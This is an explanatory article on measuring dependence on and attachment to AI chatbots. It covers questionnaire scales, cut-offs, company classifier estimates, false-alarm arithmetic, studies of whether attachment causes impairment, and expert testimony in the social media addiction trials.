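| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | 8 items, from 1 to 7 | Excessive trust, compulsive use, difficulty without the chatbot | Only as trouble coping without it |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 11 items, from 1 to 5 | Preoccupation, negative consequences, withdrawal | Included, mainly as poorer performance and self-confidence |

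The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale follows the American criteria for Internet gaming disorder. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study, used it to measure compulsive use that damages several areas of life. The study measured emotional dependence on a separate scale, so researchers can identify people who have one problem without the other.

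Many questionnaires combine very different statements into one score. The items in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) include losing sleep and putting off necessary tasks because of AI, which are signs of impairment. Another item is "I become fully absorbed when using AI conversational agents", but a contented reader could say the same about novels. Respondents also rate whether they have lost interest in things they used to enjoy "due to" using AI. Loss of interest is also a symptom of depression, so a depressed respondent has to judge whether AI use or depression caused it.

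The PUCAI-6 has a similar problem, because researchers average its six answers. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* and *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* reword two of the items for generative AI (GAI) as "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success" and "I felt an urge to use GAI more and more".

User A, who functions well, thinks about a companion all day and finds it relaxing. A might answer 5 on salience and mood modification and 1 on the other four items. User B, who misses work and has failed three times to stop, might answer 5 on conflict and relapse and 1 on the other four. Both average 2.3, although only B needs help.

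One item on the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale reads "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable". A short-sighted person would say the same about glasses. People can struggle without something that has done them no harm, so this item measures need but does not show whether chatbot use has impaired the person.

Of the four scales, only the Generative AI Dependency Scale is known to have included tolerance at first and then dropped it. *Generative artificial intelligence dependency* (Goh, 2025) describes six studies in the United States and Singapore that produced the scale. *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026) reports that the developers began with 30 items. They dropped tolerance because people who become more efficient with AI do not necessarily need more of it to get the same effect. They also removed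 mood regulation because it overlapped heavily with negative consequences.

Dropping tolerance as a criterion makes sense for AI companions too. But the scale still includes withdrawal, so a person grieving for a companion after an update could score high.

A separate subscale for impairment ought to help. Isbulan and colleagues included one in their 18-item questionnaire, but it combines loss of control with negative consequences. In their survey of 803 students, daily users scored higher on all four subscales. This might mean that heavy use causes harm, or that daily users agree more readily with statements about relying on AI.

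### Where the cut-offs come from

Vasiliu reports no clinically tested cut-off for any of the scales he reviewed. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026) confirm that the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no such cut-off and treat its score as a matter of degree. Alkan and colleagues likewise interpret a higher score on the Generative AI Dependency Scale simply as more dependency.

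Barrios and colleagues gave the same students a depression questionnaire, the PHQ-2, which does have a tested cut-off. It has two questions and a maximum score of 6, and a score of 3 or more suggests major depression. This cut-off correctly identifies about 83% of people with the disorder (its sensitivity) and about 92% of people without it (its specificity). Researchers can calculate these figures because they can compare the score with a diagnostic interview, but there is no agreed interview for a disorder of AI attachment.

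Some researchers therefore derive a cut-off from the scores themselves. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* proposes 40 points as the threshold for being at risk. The scores of its 241 respondents ran from 16 to 80, with an average of 38. A clustering program split them into two groups, centred on about 32 and 53. The midpoint between the two centres was 42, which the paper takes as support for its threshold.

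But such a program will divide almost any spread of scores into two groups if a researcher asks for two. It could divide people by height into short and tall, but that would not show that being tall is a disorder. The proposed threshold is also only two points above the average, so a fairly typical student can count as at risk.

*Psychometric Properties of the Problematic Internet Use Questionnaire Short-Form (PIUQ-SF-6)*, an earlier paper on adolescents' internet use, is more cautious about the same practice. It says a statistical cut-off "will have to suffice" until someone validates it clinically. Its threshold has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%, but these figures are based on a group that a statistical model had identified as at risk, so they do not show how often a clinician would agree with the score.

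### Three meanings of problematic use

Even a well-chosen cut-off is of little use if researchers disagree about what they are measuring. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review from July 2026, started with 1,664 records and kept 37 studies. More than half of the studies surveyed university students, and 17 came from China. The reviewers found three broad meanings of problematic AI use:

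- **Behavioural addiction or compulsive use:** the person has lost control over using AI.
- **Cognitive overreliance:** the person hands over so much thinking to AI that their own skills or judgement may suffer.
- **Psychological and emotional dependence:** the person has formed a bond with AI or needs it emotionally.

Eight studies gave no clear definition of the problem they studied. Dagnino and colleagues compared the questionnaire items with each study's stated subject and found that others defined one problem and measured another. Six studies defined the problem as psychological or emotional dependence, but four of them used items about addiction or compulsive behaviour. Only one used items mainly about the emotional bond, and the last used a mixture or was unclear.

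This can mislead people who cite these studies as evidence about AI companions. Researchers may report that lonely people are more emotionally dependent on AI when they have found that lonely people use AI more compulsively. Both might be true, but they would call for different kinds of help.

One questionnaire combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", so a student who cannot stop asking it for help with essays and a man who is happily in love with it could get the same total. The questionnaire also included always preferring ChatGPT for finding information, which might only mean that ChatGPT works well. The reviewers argue that use is problematic when it involves functional impairment, loss of control or distress, and that several studies measured frequency or preference instead.

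Dagnino and colleagues searched for studies in July 2025, so they missed the newest questionnaires. Their comparison also depends on their own reading of the items. Still, a reader needs no clinical data to check whether a questionnaire matches a definition, and mismatches appear in too many of the studies to be explained by carelessness in a few.

### Whether addiction scales are bound to find addiction

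Many of the questionnaires began as scales for something else. Dagnino and colleagues traced items to scales for social media, smartphones, computers and fast food. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* adapted a ten-item smartphone addiction scale by replacing "smartphones" with "generative AI" and adjusting several items to students' lives.

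Critics say this reasoning is circular. A researcher who assumes that AI use resembles addiction borrows questionnaire items written for addicts, then reports that AI addiction exists when some users agree with those items. Vasiliu warns of a "conceptual tautology", and Dagnino and colleagues complain that most such scales "presuppose rather than test" the resemblance.

The usual statistical checks cannot show whether a questionnaire separates disorder from enthusiasm. Factor analysis shows whether answers to different items rise and fall together, and reliability tests show whether the items give consistent results. In Ciudad-Fernández's example of dance, an addiction scale would probably pass both checks because its items would pick up different signs of the same enthusiasm, but most of the keen dancers would still be well.

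Questionnaire items borrowed from another diagnosis can also change meaning when applied to AI use. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) uses nine items in the style of the gaming diagnosis. One concerns difficulty not using AI while doing something else, such as schoolwork. Unlike a teenager who games during homework, one who uses AI may be using it to do the homework. Another item concerns hiding one's use from others. Some students hide AI use because their school bans it, and some people hide a chatbot partner because they fear ridicule.

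The answers still have some value despite the charge of circularity. If nobody reported failed attempts to cut down, that would be evidence against an addiction. The team that adapted the smartphone scale also did not assume that problematic AI use was equivalent to smartphone addiction. Such a questionnaire can show that some people feel out of control, but not whether this reflects a distinct disorder or something else, such as depression or a busy term.

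Evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as exam results, sleep records or clinical interviews, would help. So far the results are mixed. Goh found that people who scored higher on the Generative AI Dependency Scale tended to procrastinate more, perform tasks less well and feel lonelier. Barrios and colleagues tested 200 students in Paraguay and found that those with anxiety scored slightly higher on the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale. The difference disappeared after they accounted for the students' backgrounds and studies, and they found no significant link between scores and depressive symptoms.

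A sample of 200 could be too small to detect a modest effect, but the result is a good reason not to treat a high score as a sign of illness. The borrowed items may also fail to measure what is new about chatbots. Dagnino and colleagues point out that tolerance and withdrawal are poor ways to detect a preference for AI over human company, which may worry a companion user's family far more than either symptom.

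### What companies count

Many users write about how attached they are, so a company does not have to ask them. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". At about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

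OpenAI's definition tries to separate healthy engagement from worrying use, such as when someone shows signs of an exclusive attachment to the model "at the expense of" their relationships, well-being or obligations. That comes close to functional impairment. But the published figure of 1.2 million people covers "potentially" heightened attachment, and OpenAI does not say how many of them had actually neglected anything.

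OpenAI also warns that small changes in measurement can greatly change the estimate because such conversations are rare. It accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, but gives no accuracy figures for the classifier behind the 0.15%.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published more detail with two outside colleagues. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on several scales, including these two:

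| Level | Attachment | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user treats Claude as a tool for tasks | Claude is one resource among many |
| Mild | Pleasant routines, but an independent sense of self-worth | Habitual checking or some discomfort without AI, but normal functioning |
| Moderate | A strong bond that replaces relationships, e.g. "you understand me better than anyone" | Difficulty functioning without AI, and distress when it is unavailable |
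| Severe | An identity bound up with AI, e.g. "I don't know who I am without you" | Inability to function without AI, e.g. getting through the day |

Enjoying a nightly chat therefore counts as only mild attachment, and even having a chatbot replace a close friend counts as moderate. Severe attachment occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also grouped 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe attachment by theme, and Claude's most common roles in them were substitute therapist and romantic partner. If those were all the conversations at these levels, they made up about one in 360 of the total.

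The attachment levels describe the user's bond with the AI, and even the severe level need not involve impairment. A user who tells a companion that it understands them better than anyone might get a moderate rating despite sleeping and working well. Another might spend 40 minutes a day asking for advice but express no affection, and get no attachment rating. Sharma and colleagues treat attachment as something that may make a person easier to influence, and they say that such factors are not harms in themselves.

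Their scale for reliance comes closer to measuring impairment, but it mostly describes how someone would manage without AI. One illustrative phrase from the severe conversations, "my brain cannot hold structure alone", could come from a person whose life is deteriorating because of a chatbot, or from someone with an attention disorder who now gets to work on time with its help. A clinician could ask what the person's life was like before the chatbot, but the researchers had only single conversations and could not follow anyone over time.

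The accuracy test was also lenient. More than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but a program that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except "severe". A cut-off has to make distinctions like the one between mild and moderate attachment. The first screening missed about one in ten relevant conversations. The authors warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

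### Why the figures can differ a hundredfold

In one study, 32.7% of 248 Zimbabwean students showed addictive patterns, more than two hundred times OpenAI's 0.15%. Another study classed 17% to 24% of Chinese adolescents as dependent on AI. The Zimbabwean and OpenAI figures could still both be accurate for what they measured.

The studies covered different people and problems. The Zimbabwean students used AI largely for coursework, and a student can depend on it for essays without feeling affection for it. OpenAI looked for signs of emotional attachment among all its weekly users, including people who had asked for practical help such as a recipe.

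The methods also use different evidence. A questionnaire can cover months of someone's life and prompt them to report things they would never mention to a chatbot, while a classifier can use only what the user wrote. But students can exaggerate on a questionnaire or tick "agree" without much thought.

An invented example shows how much these differences can change the reported rate. Suppose 30% of a group score above a low cut-off for dependence on AI. If one in ten of them would also score above a strict cut-off, 3% remain. If only one in five of those has an emotional problem rather than a coursework problem, 0.6% remain. If a quarter of those write something revealing in a given week, the classifier finds 0.15%. A newspaper could report either 30% or 0.15% as the rate of AI dependence in the same group.

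The unit counted also affects the rate. OpenAI's figures differ fivefold depending on whether it counts users or messages. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so their rates are not directly comparable with either.

### Why most alarms would be false

A company might use a classifier to find attached users and offer them help. If the problem is rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly flag the wrong people. The calculation below uses OpenAI's 0.15% as the true rate for a million users. It assumes a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, since OpenAI has not given its own accuracy figures.

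1. Of the million users, 1,500 are real cases and 998,500 are not.
2. The classifier catches 90% of the real cases, which is 1,350 people, and misses 150.
3. It wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is 9,985 people.
4. It flags 11,335 people altogether, and 1,350 of them, or about 12%, are real cases.

So about seven in eight flagged users would not have the problem. Better sensitivity would barely help. If the classifier caught every real case, only 13% of the flags would be right. The result depends far more on specificity, as the table shows with sensitivity still at 90%:

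| Assumed specificity | False alarms per million users | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49,925 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | 93% |

The internet questionnaire for adolescents has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%. In its sample, where about 14% counted as at risk, 87% of the flags were right. Among ChatGPT's users, where the problem is much rarer, only about 6% of the flags from an equally accurate test would be right. A test can therefore be useful in a clinic, where many patients have the problem, but almost useless across a whole platform.

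False alarms also inflate estimates of how common the problem is. In the worked example, the classifier flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true rate. If OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users its system flagged, and the specificity was 99.9%, about two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but it does not say so in its article.

How much the errors matter depends on what happens to the people flagged. A reminder to take a break delays a contented user by a few seconds, so a company could send thousands of unnecessary ones. Locking someone out of an account, or telling a parent that a child is addicted, would need much stronger evidence. A second check would help, although another classifier reading the same conversation might well repeat the first one's mistake. A few questions about sleep, work and friends would add information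 that the conversation may not contain.

False alarms are a problem even for regulators who only compare apps and never need to identify a user. Suppose 0.30% of users on one app are real cases, against 0.15% on another. With the same assumed accuracy, the classifier would flag 1.27% of users on the first app and 1.13% on the second, so a twofold difference in real cases would look like a difference of about 12%.

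Reviewers could recover the difference by checking a random sample of flagged users on each app. About 21% of the flags would be right on the worse app and 12% on the other. But the reviewers would first have to agree on what counts as a case. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. They could at least read what they were rating, whereas someone judging impairment from a chat has to infer how the user lives.

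## Whether attachment causes impairment

Even a questionnaire that identified every impaired user would not show what caused the impairment. In the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, people who used AI compulsively were consistently lonelier and more depressed. But most of these studies surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether compulsive use causes loneliness and depression or results from them.

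All four positions depend on whether attachment causes impairment. If it does, limiting attachment protects people, and both an addiction diagnosis and a rule about design address the source of the problem. If depression or loneliness comes first, dependence on a chatbot may be a symptom, as those who would rely on existing diagnoses suspect. A time limit could then take away a comfort and leave the illness untreated. A clinician who judges by impairment still has to decide whether to treat the dependence or the illness first. Courts face a similar question when they ask whether a product can cause a type of harm at all.

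### Teenagers followed from spring to autumn

The best-known evidence that distress comes first is from China. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,843 adolescents, aged 13 on average, in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. It measured dependence on AI with five statements adapted from smartphone addiction scales. The share who scored above the cut-off rose from 17.14% to 24.19%.

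Depression predicted later dependence. Among teenagers who were equally dependent in spring, those who scored one standard deviation higher on depression (roughly the typical distance from the average) scored about 0.10 standard deviations higher on dependence in autumn. The figure for anxiety was 0.08. The figure for dependence predicting later depression or anxiety was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

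The researchers also asked the teenagers why they used AI. Those who used it to escape their problems or avoid being alone tended to become more dependent, while using it for entertainment or to look things up made no difference. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* also found escape and social motives to be the strongest predictors of AI dependence. Huang and colleagues think these motives explain how distress leads to dependence, but the motives apparently explain only a small part of the link. They estimated depression's overall effect at about 0.10, of which only 0.008 came through escape and 0.005 through social motives.

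Unlike a single survey, two waves of data can show that depression came before a rise in dependence. But they cannot rule out a common cause, such as a family divorce that made a teenager depressed by spring and dependent on AI by autumn. They would also miss harm that fades within weeks or takes years to develop.

One of the five statements this study used to measure dependence was that AI use jeopardised the teenager's studies and relationships. Agreement with it rose from 9.35% to 14.08%. Because the researchers counted this harm as part of dependence, they could not test whether dependence causes it. They tested only whether dependence leads to anxiety or depression.

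The technology has also changed. The researchers counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so many of the teenagers probably had much simpler programs in mind. The study is therefore weak evidence about Character.AI. Little newer research has followed teenagers over time, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, calls such evidence "especially limited".

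### Voice, text and time spent

A randomised trial deals with the problem of what came first, because chance decides who gets which chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran one at the MIT Media Lab with researchers from OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations:

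- **How they talked to it:** by text, with a neutral voice, or with an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive.
- **What they talked about:** anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were most grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as how history shaped technology.

After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice mode were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. The groups did not clearly differ in how much they socialised. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who talked about anything they liked, but less dependent. All these differences were at most about a tenth of a point on scales that ran to 4 or 5.

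These results are also provisional. People with the engaging voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed, so the assigned version affected the time spent. Adjusting for that time can therefore distort the comparison between versions.

The trial's better-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. This result does not come from random assignment, because participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have chatted more and seen fewer friends because of the break-up.

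Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes. The trial could also reveal little about serious impairment, because hardly any participants had it. After a week, the average score for problematic use was 1.2, where 1 is the lowest score.

### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

A larger British trial tested attachment more directly by varying how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions. The coldest was formal and avoided any relationship. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a strong interest in the user.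 The team, mostly from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one version and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The relationship-seeking versions did create attachment. On a 100-point scale, people who used them were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and about 6 points keener on future AI companionship, than people who used the relationship-avoiding versions. Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm version, since the warmest put some people off. The researchers also tested 100 models and found that those from 2025 were typically a little less warm than the version that created the most attachment.

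Meanwhile, the relationship-seeking versions' lead over the others in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. The researchers looked for people who increasingly missed the chatbot while enjoying it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, there was about one more for every 11 people.

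Yet relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and connection to other people). The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to make an average effect larger than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely in either direction. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with people who used the chatbot only once suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm, but people were not randomly assigned to the single-use group.

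This trial is the strongest evidence that a company's design choices can cause attachment. It also shows that attachment can grow within a month without visible harm to the average person, which supports judging attachment and harm separately. But it does not show that strong attachment is safe. Suppose a 60-point rise in attachment lowered emotional health by a third of a standard deviation. If the effect were proportional, a 6-point rise would lower it by about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for this trial to detect.

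A smaller American trial tested a real companion app. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. De Freitas points out in his review that, four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. Only 155 people finished, however, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

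It also gives a reason to doubt what users say about their own relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had improved their relationships, but their scores on a separate measure of social health had not changed more than other people's. A user who says that a companion has helped their marriage may be right, but it would be wise to get the spouse's account as well.

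### What happens over a year

People rarely lose a job or their friends within four weeks, so longer studies are needed. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. But heavy users tended to remain so, and those who were still heavily involved a year later had lower well-being than their starting scores would suggest. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link between heavy use and lower well-being.

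The researchers' explanation is that AI companions displace human company. This is plausible, but they measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside current use and well-being. Someone who had moved to a new city and lost touch with friends could have become unhappy first and then chatted more. The people who returned for the second survey had also started with lower well-being and used the chatbots less intensively than those who did not return. The researchers adjusted for known differences, but 63% of the sample was missing, so unknown differences could have affected the results.

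Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed people four times, which makes it easier to see whether isolation or chatbot use came first. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the sample was 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, of whom 979 completed all four surveys. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Those who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated after another four months.

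If this finding holds up, loneliness and chatbot use each make the other worse. But the evidence that chatbot use does harm rests on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected later. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

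There is even less evidence on work and study. In the Zimbabwean survey Vasiliu describes, students with more severe addictive patterns also did worse academically. But the researchers surveyed them only once, and the poor results may have come first, since a student who is already failing has good reason to lean on AI. The trials measured mood, loneliness and social life, but not whether anyone missed work or failed a course.

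### Relief now and dependence later

Companions seem to relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found correlational evidence of this in reviews of companion apps, and reported an experiment in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person.

The benefit looks smaller over two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-term university students did one of three things each day: text another first-year student they did not know, chat with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. But after two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Sam's messages were more empathetic than the human partners', so a lack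 of sympathetic words cannot explain the result. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people also need to give support, which a chatbot does not need.

These findings are compatible, because a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without making them any less lonely a month later. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, says a starving person with only potato chips should eat them, but should not let them replace better food. She also says nobody knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

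Relief and dependence can also exist in the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. A man's nightly chats might make him feel less alone but leave him exhausted at work. He could also end up lonelier if the chats gradually replaced evenings with friends, even though each chat made him feel better. No study has yet followed the same people closely enough to show how often this happens.

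Studies have reached conflicting findings about who benefits. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* surveyed people in Guangzhou, China, and found that those who used AI for companionship were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. Among these users, though, the more dependent were lonelier. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Age, culture or the choice of app could explain the difference. Until the reason is known, a rule that keeps isolated people away from AI companions could harm the people it is meant to protect.

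### Studies that would settle the question

One useful study would recruit people as they begin using a companion and follow them for at least a year. Every month, the researchers would record sleep, missed work or classes, contact with friends, mood and attachment. They could see whether B's attachment grew before or after B started missing work. With B's permission, they could use attendance records, which would be better evidence than B's memory.

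A stronger study would randomly assign some users to give up their AI companion. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they compared people who stopped using AI with a control group. Loneliness fell more among those who stopped, especially those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. The time they usually spent on AI each day made no difference to the benefit. But they gave up a general assistant, and the result may not apply to people giving up a companion they love.

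For companions, researchers could recruit impaired users who already want to cut down, and let chance decide who stops now and who stops in six months. The first few weeks could mislead, because grief might make even a helpful separation look harmful. The results over the following months would be more informative:

| What happens to those who stop | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Work and friendships improve, and the sadness passes | The attachment was causing some of the impairment |
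| Work and friendships stay the same, and loneliness gets worse | The companion was a comfort, and something else was causing the impairment |
| Work improves, but loneliness gets worse | The companion was doing both harm and good |

A third group could stop using the AI and text a person every day, to test whether human contact replaces the lost comfort. People at risk of suicide would need other support first, and it might be wrong to include them at all.

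Detecting rare harms requires much larger trials. Suppose 1% of people would lose a job or drop out of a course within a year anyway, and a companion raises that to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical significance level, researchers would need about 7,700 people in each of two groups. Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 people across five versions of their chatbot.

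Companies already have enough users to run a randomized experiment. They could switch off one feature, such as unprompted messages, for a random group of users and ask everyone about sleep, work and friends a year later. Researchers could also study restrictions that companies have already imposed. When Character.AI phased out access for under-18s, 17-year-olds lost their companions while 18-year-olds kept theirs. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so a difference in their later grades, sleep or friendships would be good evidence of the companions' effects, provided that not too many 17-year-olds had lied about their age.

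## Whether courts need a recognised diagnosis

No chatbot lawsuit, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and the cases against OpenAI, has tested at trial whether courts need a recognised diagnosis. The closest guide is the American litigation over social media addiction, another condition that neither the DSM nor the ICD lists. Thousands of cases are pending against companies such as Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. The companies have argued that judges should not let experts testify to a jury about a disorder that psychiatry has not recognised.

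### How judges screen experts

In an American jury trial, the judge decides which experts the jury may hear. Under *Sargon*, a 2012 decision, California judges must exclude an opinion that is speculative, that relies on material no expert could reasonably use, or that the material does not support. They look at the expert's method and leave the jury to choose between scientists who disagree.

Federal courts apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods and the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case. The rule was amended in 2023 to emphasise that judges must decide this themselves before the jury hears the testimony.

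An expert may testify about general or specific causation. General causation means that a product can cause a type of harm in at least some group of people. Specific causation means that it harmed this plaintiff. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California cases, explains the difference in *Social Media Cases*, her Los Angeles Superior Court ruling of 22 September 2025 on the plaintiffs' experts.

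She relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a son blamed his father's fatal lymphoma on diesel exhaust at work. The trial judge had excluded three experts because no study linked diesel exhaust to that particular cancer. The appeal court reversed the decision. It held that an expert may infer a cause from the wider evidence before anyone has published the same conclusion, partly because the first victims of a new hazard would otherwise never get a hearing.

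Courts can still exclude expert testimony that has too little support. In the *Onglyza* cases (2023), an expert concluded from one clinical trial that a diabetes drug caused heart failure, though the trial's researchers had warned that the finding might be a false positive. He admitted that it could have been chance, and he did not consider other human studies that had found no link. The judge excluded his testimony, and the appeal court agreed.

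### Kuhl's ruling on "addiction"

The companies objected to several of the plaintiffs' eleven experts on general causation because DSM-5 has no entry for social media addiction. Kuhl answered each time that the missing entry "does not, without more, justify excluding" an expert who believes the condition exists. The companies had cited no authority for a stricter rule, and they could raise the point in cross-examination.

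Her reasoning is clearest on the psychiatrist Ramin Mojtabai. She wrote that the question was whether he could reliably conclude that social media use harms mental health, not whether the manual lists an addiction to it. Her court therefore did not require a recognised diagnosis before an expert could testify, though such a diagnosis can affect how much a jury believes the expert.

Kuhl did not rule that social media addiction is real. The psychiatrist Kara Bagot had testified that "addiction", "overuse", "problematic use" and "compulsive use" all describe equivalent disorders, and Kuhl thought the companies were merely arguing over words. She also accepted the "4 Cs" (control, compulsion, craving and consequences) that Anna Lembke, a professor of addiction medicine at Stanford, uses to recognise addiction, because they are a simplified version of the DSM's criteria for substance use disorders.

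The companies said that Lembke's criteria would turn almost any pleasure into an addiction. One of their lawyers asked her about someone who runs three miles every other day and gets irritable after missing a run. Lembke would not diagnose an addiction, because she had heard nothing about loss of control or harmful consequences. Her answer deals with the problem of the keen dancer only because she looks for both of these as well as enthusiasm.

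Kuhl admitted ten of the eleven experts and excluded Lotte Rubaek, a Danish clinical psychologist who leads work on self-harm and has treated young people for many years. Rubaek had not systematically reviewed the research, and the plaintiffs could not point to a reliable method behind her opinion that features such as notifications contribute to self-harm. Kuhl accepted that Rubaek could judge what had contributed to a patient's injury, but general causation required more.

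By contrast, Kuhl allowed testimony from Drew Cingel, a communication researcher who has studied adolescents and media for over 15 years. Because he is not a psychologist, he cannot define a medical diagnosis, but he can testify that social media can harm mental health. An expert on general causation did not need to be able to diagnose patients, and that ability alone was not enough to qualify one.

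### What the jury had to find

The first case to reach a jury was that of K.G.M., a young woman who said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (November 2025), Kuhl refused to end the case before trial. She cited Bagot's opinion that YouTube's design could cause such harm, and K.G.M.'s testimony that YouTube's autoplay feature contributed to her addiction and that social media contributed to her anxiety and depression and made her more insecure.

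At trial the defence stressed that no clinician had diagnosed K.G.M. with social media addiction. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, preferred the term "problematic use". The jury still found both companies liable on 25 March 2026. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) lists the seven questions the jury had to answer about Instagram, none of which mentions addiction or any disorder.

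| Question for the jury, in short | Would a recognised diagnosis have helped to answer it? |
|---|---|
| Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram? | Hardly, since this concerns the company's conduct |
| Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | Partly, as evidence of harm but not of its cause |
| Should Meta have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors? | Perhaps, since an official listing would have been a warning to the company |
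| Should Meta have known that users would not realise the danger? | Hardly |
| Did Meta fail to warn adequately? | No |
| Would a reasonable company have warned users? | Perhaps, for the same reason as the third question |
| Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | Partly, again only as evidence of harm |

According to Good Morning America, the jurors answered yes to every question by ten votes to two, which is enough for a civil verdict in California. They awarded $3 million in compensation, holding Meta responsible for 70% of the harm and YouTube for 30%. They also found clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed them to award punitive damages. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) puts these at $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta's share of the total was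 therefore $4.2 million.

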